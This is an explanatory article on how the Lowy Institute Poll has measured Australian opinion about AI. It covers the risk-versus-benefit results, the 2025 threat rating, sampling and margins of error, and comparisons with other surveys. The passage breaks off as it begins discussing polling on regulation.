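# The Lowy Institute Poll on artificial intelligence: risks, threat ratings and regulation

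## The Poll and the questions it has asked about AI

The Lowy Institute Poll (the Poll) is a yearly survey of what Australian adults think about foreign policy and the wider world. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, has published it since 2005. Most of its questions concern other countries, war, trade, climate and migration. The Institute first asked about AI in March 2024, and by November 2026 it had done so in four surveys, using two quite different questions. Majorities have said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and commentators cite that finding in debates over how Australia should regulate AI. The strength of the finding as evidence depends on whom the Institute surveyed and how it worded the questions.

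Michael Fullilove, the Institute's executive director, wrote in a preface to the twentieth edition that the Poll aims to help understand how Australians see the world and to give them a say on foreign policy. Ryan Neelam, who directed the Institute's Public Opinion and Foreign Policy Program, wrote that edition and the next. *Poll 2024* (Neelam, 2024) introduced AI as a subject, and *Poll 2025* (Neelam, 2025) reported on it as a possible threat to the country. Charles Lyons-Jones, a research fellow in the same program, now oversees the survey. *Poll 2026* (Lyons-Jones, 2026) returned to the 2024 question.

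### How the survey works

The Institute publishes the report, but the Social Research Centre, a survey organisation, does the interviewing. It draws respondents from Life in Australia, a probability-based panel, which means the Centre recruited the members at random, by landline, mobile phone or address. Members have agreed to answer surveys regularly. People cannot volunteer to join, as they can with an ordinary commercial online panel. Random recruitment allows statisticians to calculate a margin of error, the range within which a result would usually vary by chance from one sample to another. The Lowy Institute's *Methodology* (2025) describes Life in Australia as the only probability-based online panel in the country.

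About 99% of respondents answer online. The Centre telephones the remaining 1% to cover households without internet access. Panel members get a small payment for joining and $10 for each survey, as a gift card or a donation to charity.

The Poll was a telephone survey until 2017. In 2018 the Centre interviewed half the sample by phone and half online, and in 2019 the Institute completed the move to a mainly online panel. All the AI questions date from after this change. The Institute marks the change on its long-running charts because people can answer slightly differently on a screen than to an interviewer.

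Fieldwork takes two weeks each March. (The executive summary of the 2024 report gives the dates as 4–7 March, evidently a misprint for the 4–17 March on its methodology page.) Because this period is so short, the results reflect the public's mood at the time. In 2026, the interviews began two days after the United States and Israel announced strikes on Iran.

The Centre weights the answers to make the sample resemble the adult population in age, education, gender, number of adults in the household, use of a language other than English at home, state, and whether people live in a capital city. If the sample has too few people without degrees, for example, each of their answers counts for somewhat more. In 2025 the Centre also changed how it picks people from the panel, using census data and figures on how Australians voted in 2022. This made estimates related to party leaning more precise,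 but the Institute cautioned that it might also have moved results that closely follow party lines. None of the three reports breaks down the AI answers by party, so a reader cannot tell whether the caution applies to those answers.

| Fieldwork | Adults surveyed | Design effect | Completion rate | Cumulative response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–17 March 2024 | 2,028 | 1.27 | 68.2% | 1.2% |
| 3–16 March 2025 | 2,117 | 1.23 | 65.6% | 2.6% |
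| 2–15 March 2026 | 2,013 | 1.13 | 82.1% | 2.6% |

Weighting makes estimates less precise. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and the sampling method increase the variance compared with a simple random sample. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. For the 2,028 interviews in 2024, that was about 1,600.

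The Institute publishes margins of error of 2.2 percentage points for 2024 and 2026 and 2.1 for 2025. These apply to a simple random sample, so they are a little too narrow. Multiplying each by the square root of the design effect gives about 2.5 points for 2024, 2.4 for 2025 and 2.3 for 2026, for results near 50%. The margin for a change between 2024 and 2026 combines the margins for both years and is roughly 3.4 points (√(2.5² + 2.3²)), so a shift of two or three points on a repeated question could easily be due to chance.

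### What a response rate of 1.2% or 2.6% means

The cumulative response rate in the last column of the table looks alarming and is easy to misread. It reflects dropouts at every stage, including people who declined to join the panel.

Lyons-Jones gives a recruitment rate of 6.5% for 2026, so about 65 of every 1,000 people the Centre tried to recruit joined. The published figures imply that about half of those, some 32, were still members by March 2026. If the Centre had invited all 32 to take the survey, then at the completion rate of 82.1% about 26 would have finished it, or 2.6% of the original 1,000.

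Nearly all the losses came before people saw the questionnaire, and most of those invited to complete it did so. The figure therefore does not mean that 97.4% of Australians refused to give an opinion on AI. The margin of error depends on how many people answered and how the Centre sampled and weighted them, so a low response rate does not widen it.

The margin of error covers only chance. If people who join survey panels think differently about AI from people who don't, the result will be off, and a larger sample would not help. Before weighting, this error equals the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the difference in opinion between them and those who did. With 97.4% not answering, a five-point difference would put the result off by 4.9 points.

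Weighting removes only the part of the gap that comes from age, education and the other traits on the Centre's list. People willing to fill in online questionnaires year after year may well be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, or they may follow the news more closely and have read more about what AI could do wrong. A low response rate makes such bias possible but is not evidence of it. The published figures do not show which of these differences matters more, or whether either matters at all.

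The 2024 rate was less than half that of the two later years. The difference must come from recruitment to the panel and departures from it, not from willingness to take the survey, because the completion rate was slightly higher in 2024 than in 2025. The Institute does not explain the difference in its reports. It matters because a bias that shifted with the panel's membership, unlike a constant one, would not cancel out when comparing 2024 with 2026.

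### Two questions in four surveys

In March 2024 the Centre told respondents that the use of AI "is becoming increasingly widespread in the world", then asked them a risk-versus-benefit question. The question began "Weighing up the potential benefits and risks of AI, on balance, do you think", and respondents could answer that the potential risks of AI outweigh the potential benefits to society, or that the potential benefits outweigh the potential risks.

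The question about AI's risks and benefits is a forced choice between two opposed answers, with no middle position. By contrast, the Poll's 2025 question on whether social media was good or bad for democracy also let people say that it had no impact. Someone who thinks the risks and benefits of AI are about equal, or that the balance depends on the use, has to pick a side or fall into the small remainder. Neelam's 2024 report labels that remainder "Don't know". The Lowy Institute's online chart from the same year, *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2024), labels it "Don't know / neither of these", so some of these people may have had a view that neither answer fitted.

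The question also does not measure how strongly respondents feel, so one who finds the matter nearly even gives the same answer as one who fears a catastrophe. It does not define "risks" either. Lyons-Jones mentions job losses and deepfakes in the text beside the 2026 result, but the question as printed gives no such examples, so respondents supplied their own.

In March 2025 the Institute dropped the risk-versus-benefit question and instead, as Neelam notes, added AI to its threat list for the first time. The list names dangers that might harm Australia's vital interests over the next decade. Respondents rate each one separately as a "critical threat", "important but not critical" or "not an important threat at all".

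The list of threats has varied over the years. The Lowy Institute's *Threats to Australia* (2019) mentions immigration, fake news and China's growing power among the items from earlier years. The 2024 list had 13 items and did not include AI. The 2025 list had 11, including AI and American tariffs as new items, but neither was on the 2026 list. The poll therefore has only one threat rating for AI, from 2025.

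The Lowy Institute asked its risk-versus-benefit question again in March 2026. Its current online chart, *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), gives one wording for 2024 and 2026 and shows no other year. On 16 November 2026 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported a further result in *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). The report presented the new figure as continuing the same question's results from 2024 and March 2026, but gave no fieldwork dates, sample size or exact wording. The Institute commissions short extra surveys between the annual ones, such as one of 2,031 adults in May and June 2026 on the war in Iran and on fuel reserves, and the November result may come from a similar survey. Until the method is public, that result deserves less confidence than the two from March surveys.

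| Survey | What the Institute asked about AI | Answers on offer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Risk-versus-benefit question | Risks outweigh benefits, or benefits outweigh risks | Neelam |
| March 2025 | AI as one of 11 items on the threat list | Critical threat; important but not critical; not important at all | Neelam |
| March 2026 | Risk-versus-benefit question | Risks outweigh benefits, or benefits outweigh risks | Lyons-Jones |
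| Reported November 2026 | Risk-versus-benefit question | Exact wording not reported | Xinhua |

These questions do not form one series. The risk-versus-benefit question asks people to weigh AI's harm to society against its good. The threat list concerns Australia's vital interests over ten years and does not cover benefits. A person could consistently expect AI to do more good than harm and still call it a critical threat, perhaps because a hostile state might use it. Someone else could expect AI to do society more harm than good without seeing it as a great danger to the nation. A chart that placed the 2025 threat rating between the 2024 and 2026 results would therefore show a rise or fall that the Poll did not measure.

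### What the Poll has not asked

None of the 34 charts in the 2024 report or the 31 in the 2026 report concerns how governments should regulate AI, and the full 2025 report has no question on this either. The closest question in the 2025 report is about whether the United States or China will be more advanced in "the world's most important technologies" ten years from now. Neelam names AI as one of those technologies in the accompanying text, but the question does not mention it.

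The Poll sometimes includes policy questions. In 2024 the Institute asked whether people supported or opposed nine possible government policies on climate change, from a carbon tax to a ban on new coal mines, and in 2025 it asked about six. It has asked people to judge AI as a technology, but has not asked about AI policy. Other pollsters have asked Australians about regulating AI.

The closest precursor to the Poll's AI questions dates from 2019, when the Institute asked what the government's first priority should be in dealing with foreign technology. The Lowy Institute's *Foreign technology* (2026), a page of its online archive, lists this question under the same tag as the risk-versus-benefit question and reports that 44% put protecting Australians from intrusion by foreign states first. The Social Research Centre polled 2,130 adults between 12 and 25 March that year, according to The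 Canberra Times' *Climate change threat now tops Australians' concerns, Lowy poll finds*. Concern about what foreign governments might do through technology in Australia overlaps with some fears about AI, but the result is not a baseline for opinion on AI itself.

The original reports are the better starting point for checking these questions, because the Institute's website is incomplete. Its current chart of the threat list, the Lowy Institute's *Threats to Australia’s vital interests* (2026), leaves out some items from earlier years. For 2025, the chart's last two items are Russia's invasion of Ukraine and conflict in the Middle East. Neelam's report lists AI between those two and American tariffs last. Both had left the list by 2026, so the chart apparently keeps only the threats that the Institute still asks about. A reader who relied on it would conclude that the Poll had never asked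 Australians whether AI was a threat.

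## Do the risks of AI outweigh the benefits?

Australians were almost evenly divided about AI in March 2024, when 52% said its risks outweighed its benefits and 45% said the opposite. By March 2026, the split was 64% to 34%. In the survey that Xinhua reported in November 2026, 65% said the risks outweighed the benefits.

| Survey | Risks outweigh benefits | Benefits outweigh risks | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
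| March 2024 | 52% | 45% | 3% |
| March 2026 | 64% | 34% | 2% |
| Reported 16 November 2026 | 65% | Not reported | Not reported |

The Lowy Institute's chart shows that the Social Research Centre asked the same question and offered the same two answers in both March surveys, so a change of wording cannot explain the rise.

The 2024 survey did not establish that most Australians saw more risk than benefit. Once the design effect is included, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the true share could have been anywhere from 49.5% to 54.5%. The seven-point lead of risks over benefits was more secure, because its margin of error was about 4.8 points. Neelam was suitably cautious in *Artificial intelligence*, the chapter on the 2024 result, writing that a "slightly larger number" chose risks. In 2026, a clear majority saw more risk than benefit.

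The "don't know" share hardly changed, so nearly all the net movement was from benefits to risks. Individual views may have changed only slightly. On a question with only two answers, a person who found AI slightly more useful than dangerous in 2024, and slightly more dangerous than useful in 2026, counts as a complete switch. The 12-point rise measures the net share of people who switched, not how far their views moved.

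### Could the rise be chance?

The usual test compares the rise with its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For one survey, the standard error is √(design effect × p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of interviews.

- March 2024: √(1.27 × 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 2,028) = 1.25 percentage points
- March 2026: √(1.13 × 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 2,013) = 1.14 points
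- Difference between them: √(1.25² + 1.14²) = 1.69 points

With a standard error of 1.69 points, the 95% interval is 3.3 points either way (1.96 × 1.69), so the true rise was probably between 8.7 and 15.3 points. The observed rise is about seven times its standard error, and if opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion pairs of surveys. The Institute rounds its figures to whole numbers, so the unrounded rise could be from 11 to 13 points, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

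The calculation treats the two samples as independent, but both came from the same panel, so some people may have answered in both years. This overlap would normally make the estimate of change more precise.

A change in the panel's membership is a more serious alternative explanation than chance. To account for the whole rise, the 2026 panel would have to be 12 points warier of AI than the 2024 panel for reasons that weighting by age, education and other characteristics did not correct for. Other questions in the same surveys provide a rough check. Lyons-Jones reports that support for strict sanctions on Russia fell from 86% in 2024 to 83% in 2026, so not all answers shifted by close to 12 points. But answers to several questions became much more negative. The share of people pessimistic about Australia's economic performance rose from 42% to 59%, and the share who saw cultural diversity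 as positive fell from 90% to 73%.

These figures don't show whether the public became more pessimistic or the survey panel simply included more pessimistic people. The first seems more likely, because there was a war and an energy shock in the weeks around the 2026 interviews. Either way, some of the rise in concern about AI may reflect greater general pessimism rather than anything people had learned about the technology.

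The change from 64% in March to 65% in November is better read as a sign that opinion stayed roughly the same. The November survey has no published sample size. If it resembled the Institute's extra survey of May and June 2026, which had a design effect of 1.21, the 95% interval for the change is about 3.2 points either way, which is compatible with a fall of two points or a rise of four. To detect a one-point change reliably, the Institute would have to interview more than 20,000 people each time. The 13-point difference from 2024, however, would be well outside chance even if the November survey had only 1,000 respondents, provided that it used the same question and a comparable sample.

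### What happens when people can say they are unsure

The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) put a very similar question to Australians two months before the March 2026 Poll. In that survey, 46% said that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, a much lower figure than the Poll's. The 46% who called AI a critical threat in the 2025 Poll were answering a different question. The campaign favours clear, enforceable rules for AI, so its interest does not obviously explain the lower figure.

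| | The Poll, March 2026 | Safe AI Campaign, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks outweigh benefits | 64% | 46% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 34% | 33% |
| Don't know or unsure | 2% | 21% |
| Adults surveyed | 2,013 | 2,010 |
| Sample | Probability-based panel | Online, with quotas for age, gender and region |

The campaign's survey listed unsure as an answer alongside the other two, and 21% of people chose it, compared with 2% who were unsure in the Poll. The share who said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits was 18 percentage points higher in the Poll, while the share who said the benefits outweigh the risks was only one point higher.

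Among people who took a side, 58% chose risks in the campaign's survey and 65% in the Poll, so a seven-point gap remains if unsure people lean the same way as everyone else. There is some reason to think they lean further towards risks, because older people and women were more likely both to be unsure and to choose risks. The campaign's figures imply that 27% of people aged 60 and over were unsure, against 14% of those under 30, and 24% of women against 17% of men. Unsure people may also prefer the more cautious answer when pressed, although neither survey tested this.

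Differences in sampling may matter too. Talbot Mills Research, which ran the campaign's survey between 20 and 28 January, set quotas to match the population on age, gender and region, and then weighted the results. Quotas do not make a sample random, so the published margin of 2.2 points has a weaker basis than the Poll's. The survey found slightly less support for benefits than the Poll did. An online quota sample might attract people who are unusually comfortable with technology, but that would be expected to raise support for benefits, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The extra answer better explains most of the gap, though only an experiment that gave each version of the question to a random half of one sample could prove it.

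So the Poll's 64% includes many people who might have said "unsure" if the Centre had offered that answer prominently. They chose risks over benefits when asked, but they may not all have held that view before the interview. In *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, written for the Minderoo Foundation, which commissioned the campaign's survey, Calabrese (2026) wrote that "most say the risks outweigh the benefits". In that survey, 46% said so, which made them the largest group but not a majority.

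The Poll did not repeat its question in 2025, so its two March results fit a steady climb and a sudden jump equally well. In the campaign's August 2025 survey, 46% chose risks, 35% chose benefits and 19% were unsure, nearly the same as in January 2026. If the campaign's respondents are a guide, little of the change happened in the second half of 2025.

### What people were weighing

The Poll asks about risks and benefits "to society", and people can answer that differently from a question about their own lives. In the Safe AI Campaign's survey, for example, 26% of people in paid work thought AI put their own job at risk, while 54% of all adults expected it to replace more jobs than it created. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work and expects to keep their job could still reasonably say in the Poll that the risks outweigh the benefits.

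The question sets no time horizon, so one respondent may be thinking of scams this year and another of machines that escape human control in 2050. Both answer options also refer to "potential" effects, so respondents had to decide how much weight to give a disaster they considered possible but unlikely. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% might choose risks because the harm would be so great, or benefits because the catastrophe probably won't happen.

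The 64% also cannot be attributed to any particular danger. When the campaign asked people to name the biggest risk of AI in their own words, no answer came close to a majority: 22% mentioned job losses, 15% misinformation and deepfakes, 15% privacy and surveillance, 11% crime and 10% loss of control over AI. The Poll is not evidence that Australians fear mass unemployment or a takeover by machines, because respondents could answer its question without having either in mind.

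The results are very different when people are prompted with a list. The campaign asked about 17 named problems, and at least 66% said they were very or moderately concerned about each one, rising to 84% for misinformation. Yet fewer than half in the same survey said that the risks outweighed the benefits. People can worry about a risk and still expect a larger benefit, and many do. Melbourne Business School found that 65% of Australians expected a range of benefits from the use of AI in society, while 78% were concerned about a range of harms, so at least 43% must have held both views. The Poll's question makes these people choose one answer, which shows which way they lean but hides their ambivalence.

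Opinions also depend on what the AI is doing. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 2024 surveys from 29 countries and found that about six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs. Some 57% were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them. They argue that a general question can miss an important part of public opinion, because a person may welcome one use and refuse another. That criticism applies to the Poll's question, but a general question can stay the same while the technology changes, which a question about a particular product often cannot.

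Although the question's wording stayed the same, "AI" may have brought different products to mind in 2026 than in 2024. The questions just before it can also influence answers, and Lyons-Jones notes that the questionnaire followed a different order from the published report. The order would matter if, for example, respondents had just answered questions about the war in Iran. These are reasons for some caution about the exact size of the rise, but only a strong effect would produce a 12-point increase.

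### Did every age group change?

Young adults were the exception in 2024. Neelam reported that 55% of those aged 18 to 29 said the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 42% of those aged 45 to 59 and 36% of those aged 60 and over. In 2026, Lyons-Jones wrote that "this trend holds uniformly" across age, education, income and other groups, but gave no figures for them.

The sentence is ambiguous because "trend" could refer to either the 12-point rise or the new level of opinion, both of which come before it. If every age group moved by the same amount, support for benefits fell 11 points in each, and the gap between young and old remained. If every group ended at the same level, the gap disappeared, and nearly all the change happened among the young.

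| Age | Said benefits in 2024 | In 2026, if all groups moved equally | In 2026, if all groups reached the same level | Safe AI Campaign, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 44% | 34% | 41% |
| 45–59 | 42% | 31% | 34% | 30% |
| 60 and over | 36% | 25% | 34% | 19% |

The middle two columns are calculations, not survey results. The last column favours the first reading. In the campaign's survey, the youngest and oldest groups were still 22 points apart on benefits, and the figures for the two younger groups are close to what an equal shift would produce. The 30–44 group, for which Neelam gives no figure, was the most favourable at 43%. Income also made a difference. In households earning more than $100,000, 43% chose benefits and 40% chose risks.

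The first reading may also be true in a looser sense, with every group moving towards the view that the risks outweigh the benefits, and now having a majority for it, but by differing amounts. If the 2026 sample included about 400 people under 30, the margin of error for that group alone was around five points, so moderate differences could go unnoticed. Readers can settle the question by selecting groups in the Institute's online chart. On its own, the sentence is not good evidence that young and old Australians now agree about AI.

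Even if every age group shifted by the same amount, the youngest group went from a majority saying the benefits of AI outweigh the risks to probably a majority saying the risks outweigh the benefits.

### Australia and other countries

The best-known international comparison is the Pew Research Center's survey of 37 countries. In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert (2026) found that concern about AI was especially widespread in the high-income countries. According to Xinhua's summary, Australians were among the most likely to be more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reported that a median of 37% across the 37 countries were more concerned than excited. A median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. Australia tied with South Korea for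 the largest share expecting AI to reduce employment over 20 years, at 76%.

Australia ranked third among the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, with 49% of respondents more concerned than excited about AI, according to the website New Space Economy. The United States and Italy were at 50%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The median was 34%, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. The median had risen three points by 2026, but the later survey covered more countries, so the rise does not show that concern increased worldwide.

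Australia's 49% and the Poll's 64% can both be accurate, because they come from different questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how people felt about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", in the wording used for American respondents, whereas the Poll asks for a judgement about society. A person can feel uneasy about a technology and still think it does more good than harm, as many people do about flying.

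Pew also offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally so. Leaving out the middle group raises the share who were more concerned from 52% to 85%. The Poll has no middle answer, so its percentages will tend to be higher on both sides.

In the American series, the share more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, the first summer after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Australian opinion in the Poll moved sharply after March 2024, when the American figure was flat. Perhaps Australians became wary later. A similar shift may also have happened in the United States without showing in the results, since someone who stays "equally concerned and excited" can still change sides on a question that forces a choice.

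Melbourne Business School's comparison, which is closer to the Poll's subject, found that 30% of Australians believed the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share in any country it surveyed. This is near the Poll's 34%, although the other 70% did not necessarily believe the risks outweighed the benefits. Together with Pew's results, it is good evidence that Australians are unusually wary of AI by international standards.

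People in other countries have also become warier. The polling company Ipsos (2026) found that in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people had become less likely to think that AI brought more benefits than drawbacks. National rankings are also a poor guide to individuals' views. Using the 29-country data on jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery, Bautista and colleagues calculated that only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes was between countries, and the rest was between people living in the same country.

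## AI among the threats to Australia

In March 2025, 46% of Australians called AI a critical threat to the country. More people gave that rating to eight of the other ten threats on the Poll's list, led by cyberattacks from other countries at 65%. Respondents gave one of three ratings to each of these "possible threats to the vital interests of Australia in the next ten years".

The entire wording of the AI item was "Artificial intelligence". Neelam's full results are below, with a dash where the published chart gives no figure.

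| Threat, March 2025 | Critical | Important but not critical | Critical or important | Not important at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by other countries | 65% | 32% | 97% | – |
| US–China war over Taiwan | 61% | 34% | 95% | 5% |
| Severe global economic downturn | 58% | 39% | 97% | – |
| North Korea's nuclear program | 54% | 37% | 91% | 8% |
| Climate change | 54% | 30% | 84% | 16% |
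| International terrorism | 53% | 41% | 94% | 6% |
| International spread of infectious diseases | 51% | 42% | 93% | 6% |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 47% | 42% | 89% | 11% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% | 45% | 91% | 9% |
| Conflict in the Middle East | 34% | 55% | 89% | 10% |
| US tariffs on Australian exports | 29% | 61% | 90% | 9% |

AI ranked ninth, one point behind Ukraine, but that gap is too small to show which of the two more Australians considered critical. Because the same people rated both threats, the gap's standard error depends on the share who called only one of them critical, and is roughly √(design effect × share ÷ n). Neelam's report does not give that share. If people's views of AI and Ukraine were unrelated, it would be about half. The standard error would then be √(1.23 × 0.50 ÷ 2,117), or 1.7 points, and the 95% margin about 3.3 points.

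The true margin of error is probably somewhat smaller, because people who see one threat as critical tend to see others that way too. But a one-point gap would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 5% of respondents called exactly one of the two threats critical, which is hard to believe. Rounding adds to the doubt, since the unrounded gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. AI was much more clearly separated from its other neighbours, five points below infectious diseases and 12 above the Middle East, so it ranked eighth or ninth on this list.

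In total, 91% of respondents rated AI a critical or important threat, the same share as for North Korea's nuclear program. AI ranks joint sixth on this combined measure, higher than when threats are ranked by "critical" ratings alone. Climate change falls from joint fourth to last, because 16% said it was not an important threat at all.

The rank also depends on which other threats the Institute chose to list. Four items from 2024 were missing in 2025. Neelam reported the share of people who had called each one critical: 57% for conflict in the South China Sea, 53% for foreign interference, 51% for the rise of authoritarian governments and 41% for political instability in the United States. If all four had stayed on the list with the same ratings, AI would have come 12th of 15.

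Most of the other items describe an event or an act, and several name the country responsible. "Artificial intelligence" names only a technology, so respondents had to imagine the harm themselves. Someone worried about AI-assisted hacking could register that under cyberattacks instead. Someone worried about losing a job to AI might not have thought it affected the nation's vital interests. Others may have had China in mind. In the same survey, 58% expected China to be ahead of the United States in the most important technologies in ten years, and 12% expected the reverse.

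### One reading and no trend

Because AI was on the threat list only in 2025, the Poll cannot show whether the share of Australians who see it as a critical threat has risen or fallen. Lyons-Jones does not say why the Institute dropped AI from the list. The notes under the Lowy Institute's online chart explain changes in wording, such as the switch from "global warming" to "climate change", but not why the Institute adds or drops a threat.

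In 2026 the Institute restored foreign interference and the rise of authoritarian governments to its list of threats, after leaving both out in 2025, and added antisemitism and a breakdown in social cohesion. Because the list changes so much, the removal of AI is not evidence that Australians had stopped worrying about it, and the Institute may ask about it again.

The ratings of other threats also don't indicate what AI's would have been in 2026. Of the nine threats on both lists, six had lower ratings than in 2025 and three had higher ones. The share who called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a critical threat fell from 47% to 38%. The share for conflict in the Middle East rose from 34% to 56%, after the United States and Israel had begun their campaign against Iran. Since a rating can move by more than 20 points in a year, the 2025 figure for AI may be well out of date. The rise from 52%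 to 64% on the risk-versus-benefit question suggests that concern about AI grew, but it doesn't show how many more people would now call AI a critical threat.

### Why another survey put AI first

The National Security College at the Australian National University (ANU) got a result that looks very different. *No worries?* (Medcalf, Wilford and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025, 77% of Australians considered attacks using AI a major or moderate threat, the highest figure for any of the 15 threats in the survey.

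The Social Research Centre interviewed 6,049 adults for that survey and 6,013 for an earlier one in November 2024. It recruited them from Life in Australia, the same panel it uses for the Poll, so differences in the questions, rather than in the kind of sample, can explain the gap between 46% and 77%.

The College asked how serious each threat was to Australia over the next ten years and offered five answers: major, moderate, neutral, minor or no threat at all. The 77% combines the top two answers, compared with 91% for the Poll's top two. 40% of the College's respondents chose "major threat", while 46% of the Poll's chose "critical threat". These comparisons are inexact because people spread their answers differently over five options than over three.

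The College's item, "Use of artificial intelligence to attack Australian people or businesses", was also more specific. It described a hostile act with Australian victims, though it did not specify the attacker.

Four other threats appear in both surveys with fairly similar wording, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much of the difference comes from adding "moderate" to "major".

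| Threat | The Poll, March 2025: critical | The College, July 2025: major | The College, July 2025: major or moderate | Combined figure minus the Poll's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 46% | 40% | 77% | 31 points |
| Economic downturn or crisis | 58% | 30% | 75% | 17 points |
| Climate change | 54% | 38% | 67% | 13 points |
| Infectious disease or pandemic | 51% | 19% | 61% | 10 points |
| Terrorism | 53% | 20% | 59% | 6 points |

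The College's combined figure was 31 points above the Poll's share for "critical" for AI, compared with 6 to 17 points for the four other threats. If the change of scale affected AI about as much as the others, it leaves a gap of 14 to 25 points, and the mention of an attack is the most likely reason. The time between the surveys probably doesn't explain the gap, because the College's figure was already 74% in November 2024, before the Poll's 2025 interviews. The estimate is crude because the wording of the other items also differs. For example, the Poll asked about international terrorism, while the College asked about a terrorist attack in Australia.

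In the College's survey, AI was only two points ahead of a severe economic crisis on the combined measure and two points ahead of climate change on "major" alone. Even with about 6,000 interviews, chance could produce a gap nearly that large.

Answers to the College's follow-up questions suggest that AI came first more because Australians thought attacks were likely than because they expected them to be devastating. The Centre asked each respondent about five threats chosen at random, excluding any they had rated as no threat at all. Of those asked about AI attacks, 89% thought them at least likely within five years, tied with disinformation for the highest share. But 62% expected major or catastrophic consequences, which put AI joint eighth, and 13% expected catastrophic ones. By comparison, 36% thought a foreign military attack would be catastrophic, though most considered one unlikely.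 The Poll's references to "critical" threats and "vital interests" may have led people to think more about the scale of the damage, which would fit AI's lower place there, but neither survey tested this.

Only 4% of respondents said Australia was very or fully prepared for AI attacks, the lowest share for any threat, while 67% said it was slightly prepared or not prepared at all.

General anxiety seems to affect the ratings too. Half the respondents said they were worried about national security, and 87% of that half rated AI attacks a major or moderate threat. This implies that about 67% of the other respondents did.

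In November 2025 the College held eight focus groups with participants in the July survey. Much of their discussion of AI was about scams, deepfakes and imitations of relatives' voices. A nurse from Queensland said her husband had lost about $60,000 to an AI scam on Facebook that famous people seemed to endorse. Medcalf and colleagues see the discussions as a sign that survey respondents had concrete dangers in mind, but caution that some may have been thinking of cyber threats in general. Fewer than 50 volunteers are too few to establish what 6,049 respondents were thinking, but the discussions are a reason not to read the 77% as mainly a fear of hostile states or of AI escaping human control.

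The university's news site, ANU Reporter, ran the headline *Australians rate AI, economic crisis and disinformation as leading security threats*, although respondents had rated attacks that use AI, not AI itself. The article also describes Australians as "increasingly worried about AI". The figure rose from 74% to 77%, but the College had changed the scale between the two surveys. In November 2024 only the two ends had labels, "Not a threat at all" and "Very real threat", whereas in July 2025 every point had one. Ratings rose for all of the 15 threats except climate change, so the new labels could explain AI's three-point rise as easily as a change of opinion could.

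The College has not published a 2026 figure for AI. In February it asked 8,162 adults about seven threats, with "a major cyberattack targeting Australian people or businesses" in place of AI. About 78% called that a major or moderate threat, including 34% who called it major. Medcalf and colleagues note that focus group participants tended to see AI and cyber threats as connected, but a cyberattack need not involve AI, so the 78% is not directly comparable with the College's earlier figures for AI.

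### Threat lists in other countries

The closest foreign counterpart to the Poll's threat question comes from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organisation that Neelam credits as a model for some of the Poll's questions. The Council's almost identical question asks about threats to the vital interests of the United States over ten years and offers the same three ratings. *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad* (El Baz and Park, 2023) gives results from 3,242 adults interviewed in September 2023. Cyberattacks ranked first, as they did in Australia, with 72% of the American respondents calling them critical. El Baz and Park report no rating for AI.

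The Council did include AI in a separate question about which of five dangers to humanity concerned people most. Nuclear war drew 37%, climate change 30%, a pandemic 16% and AI 14%. AI was the choice of 22% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats. Respondents could pick only one danger, so someone who found AI deeply threatening, but nuclear war slightly more so, counted only towards nuclear war. The 14% is therefore not evidence that Americans were less worried about AI than the Australians in the 2025 Poll.

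The polling company Gallup also asks nearly the same question as the Poll, though its interviewers read the list aloud. In February 2023, Gallup asked Americans about 11 threats, which did not include AI. Cyberterrorism ranked first. Neither American survey therefore provides a rating to compare with Australia's 46%.

Gallup later asked about AI in a study with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technology and national security. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% of Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, including 43% who thought it very likely. A person could consider such an attack almost certain without regarding it as a critical threat, so the question is closer to the College's question about likelihood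 than to anything in the Poll. Unlike the College's question, it names foreign governments as the attackers and covers 20 years rather than five.

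## Regulation, and how commentators used the results

The Lowy Institute's annual reports show how risky Australians think AI is, but not what they want the government to do about it. The November 2026 survey doesn't appear to cover that either. Xinhua reported that 65% saw more risk than benefit, and mentioned no question about rules or laws.

In other polls, most Australians say they want some regulation of AI. How much they seem to want depends heavily on how the question is worded.

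### The pull of a "balanced" option

The most detailed figures come from the two surveys that Talbot Mills Research ran for the Safe AI Campaign. Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025) covers the earlier one, an online quota survey of 2,004 adults between 7 and 11 August 2025. The foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, commissioned the research. Respondents chose the approach they preferred for Australia from three:

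- "Strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation"
- "A balanced approach — clear rules to protect people, but still allow innovation"
- "Minimal rules — let the market decide and only regulate if issues arise"

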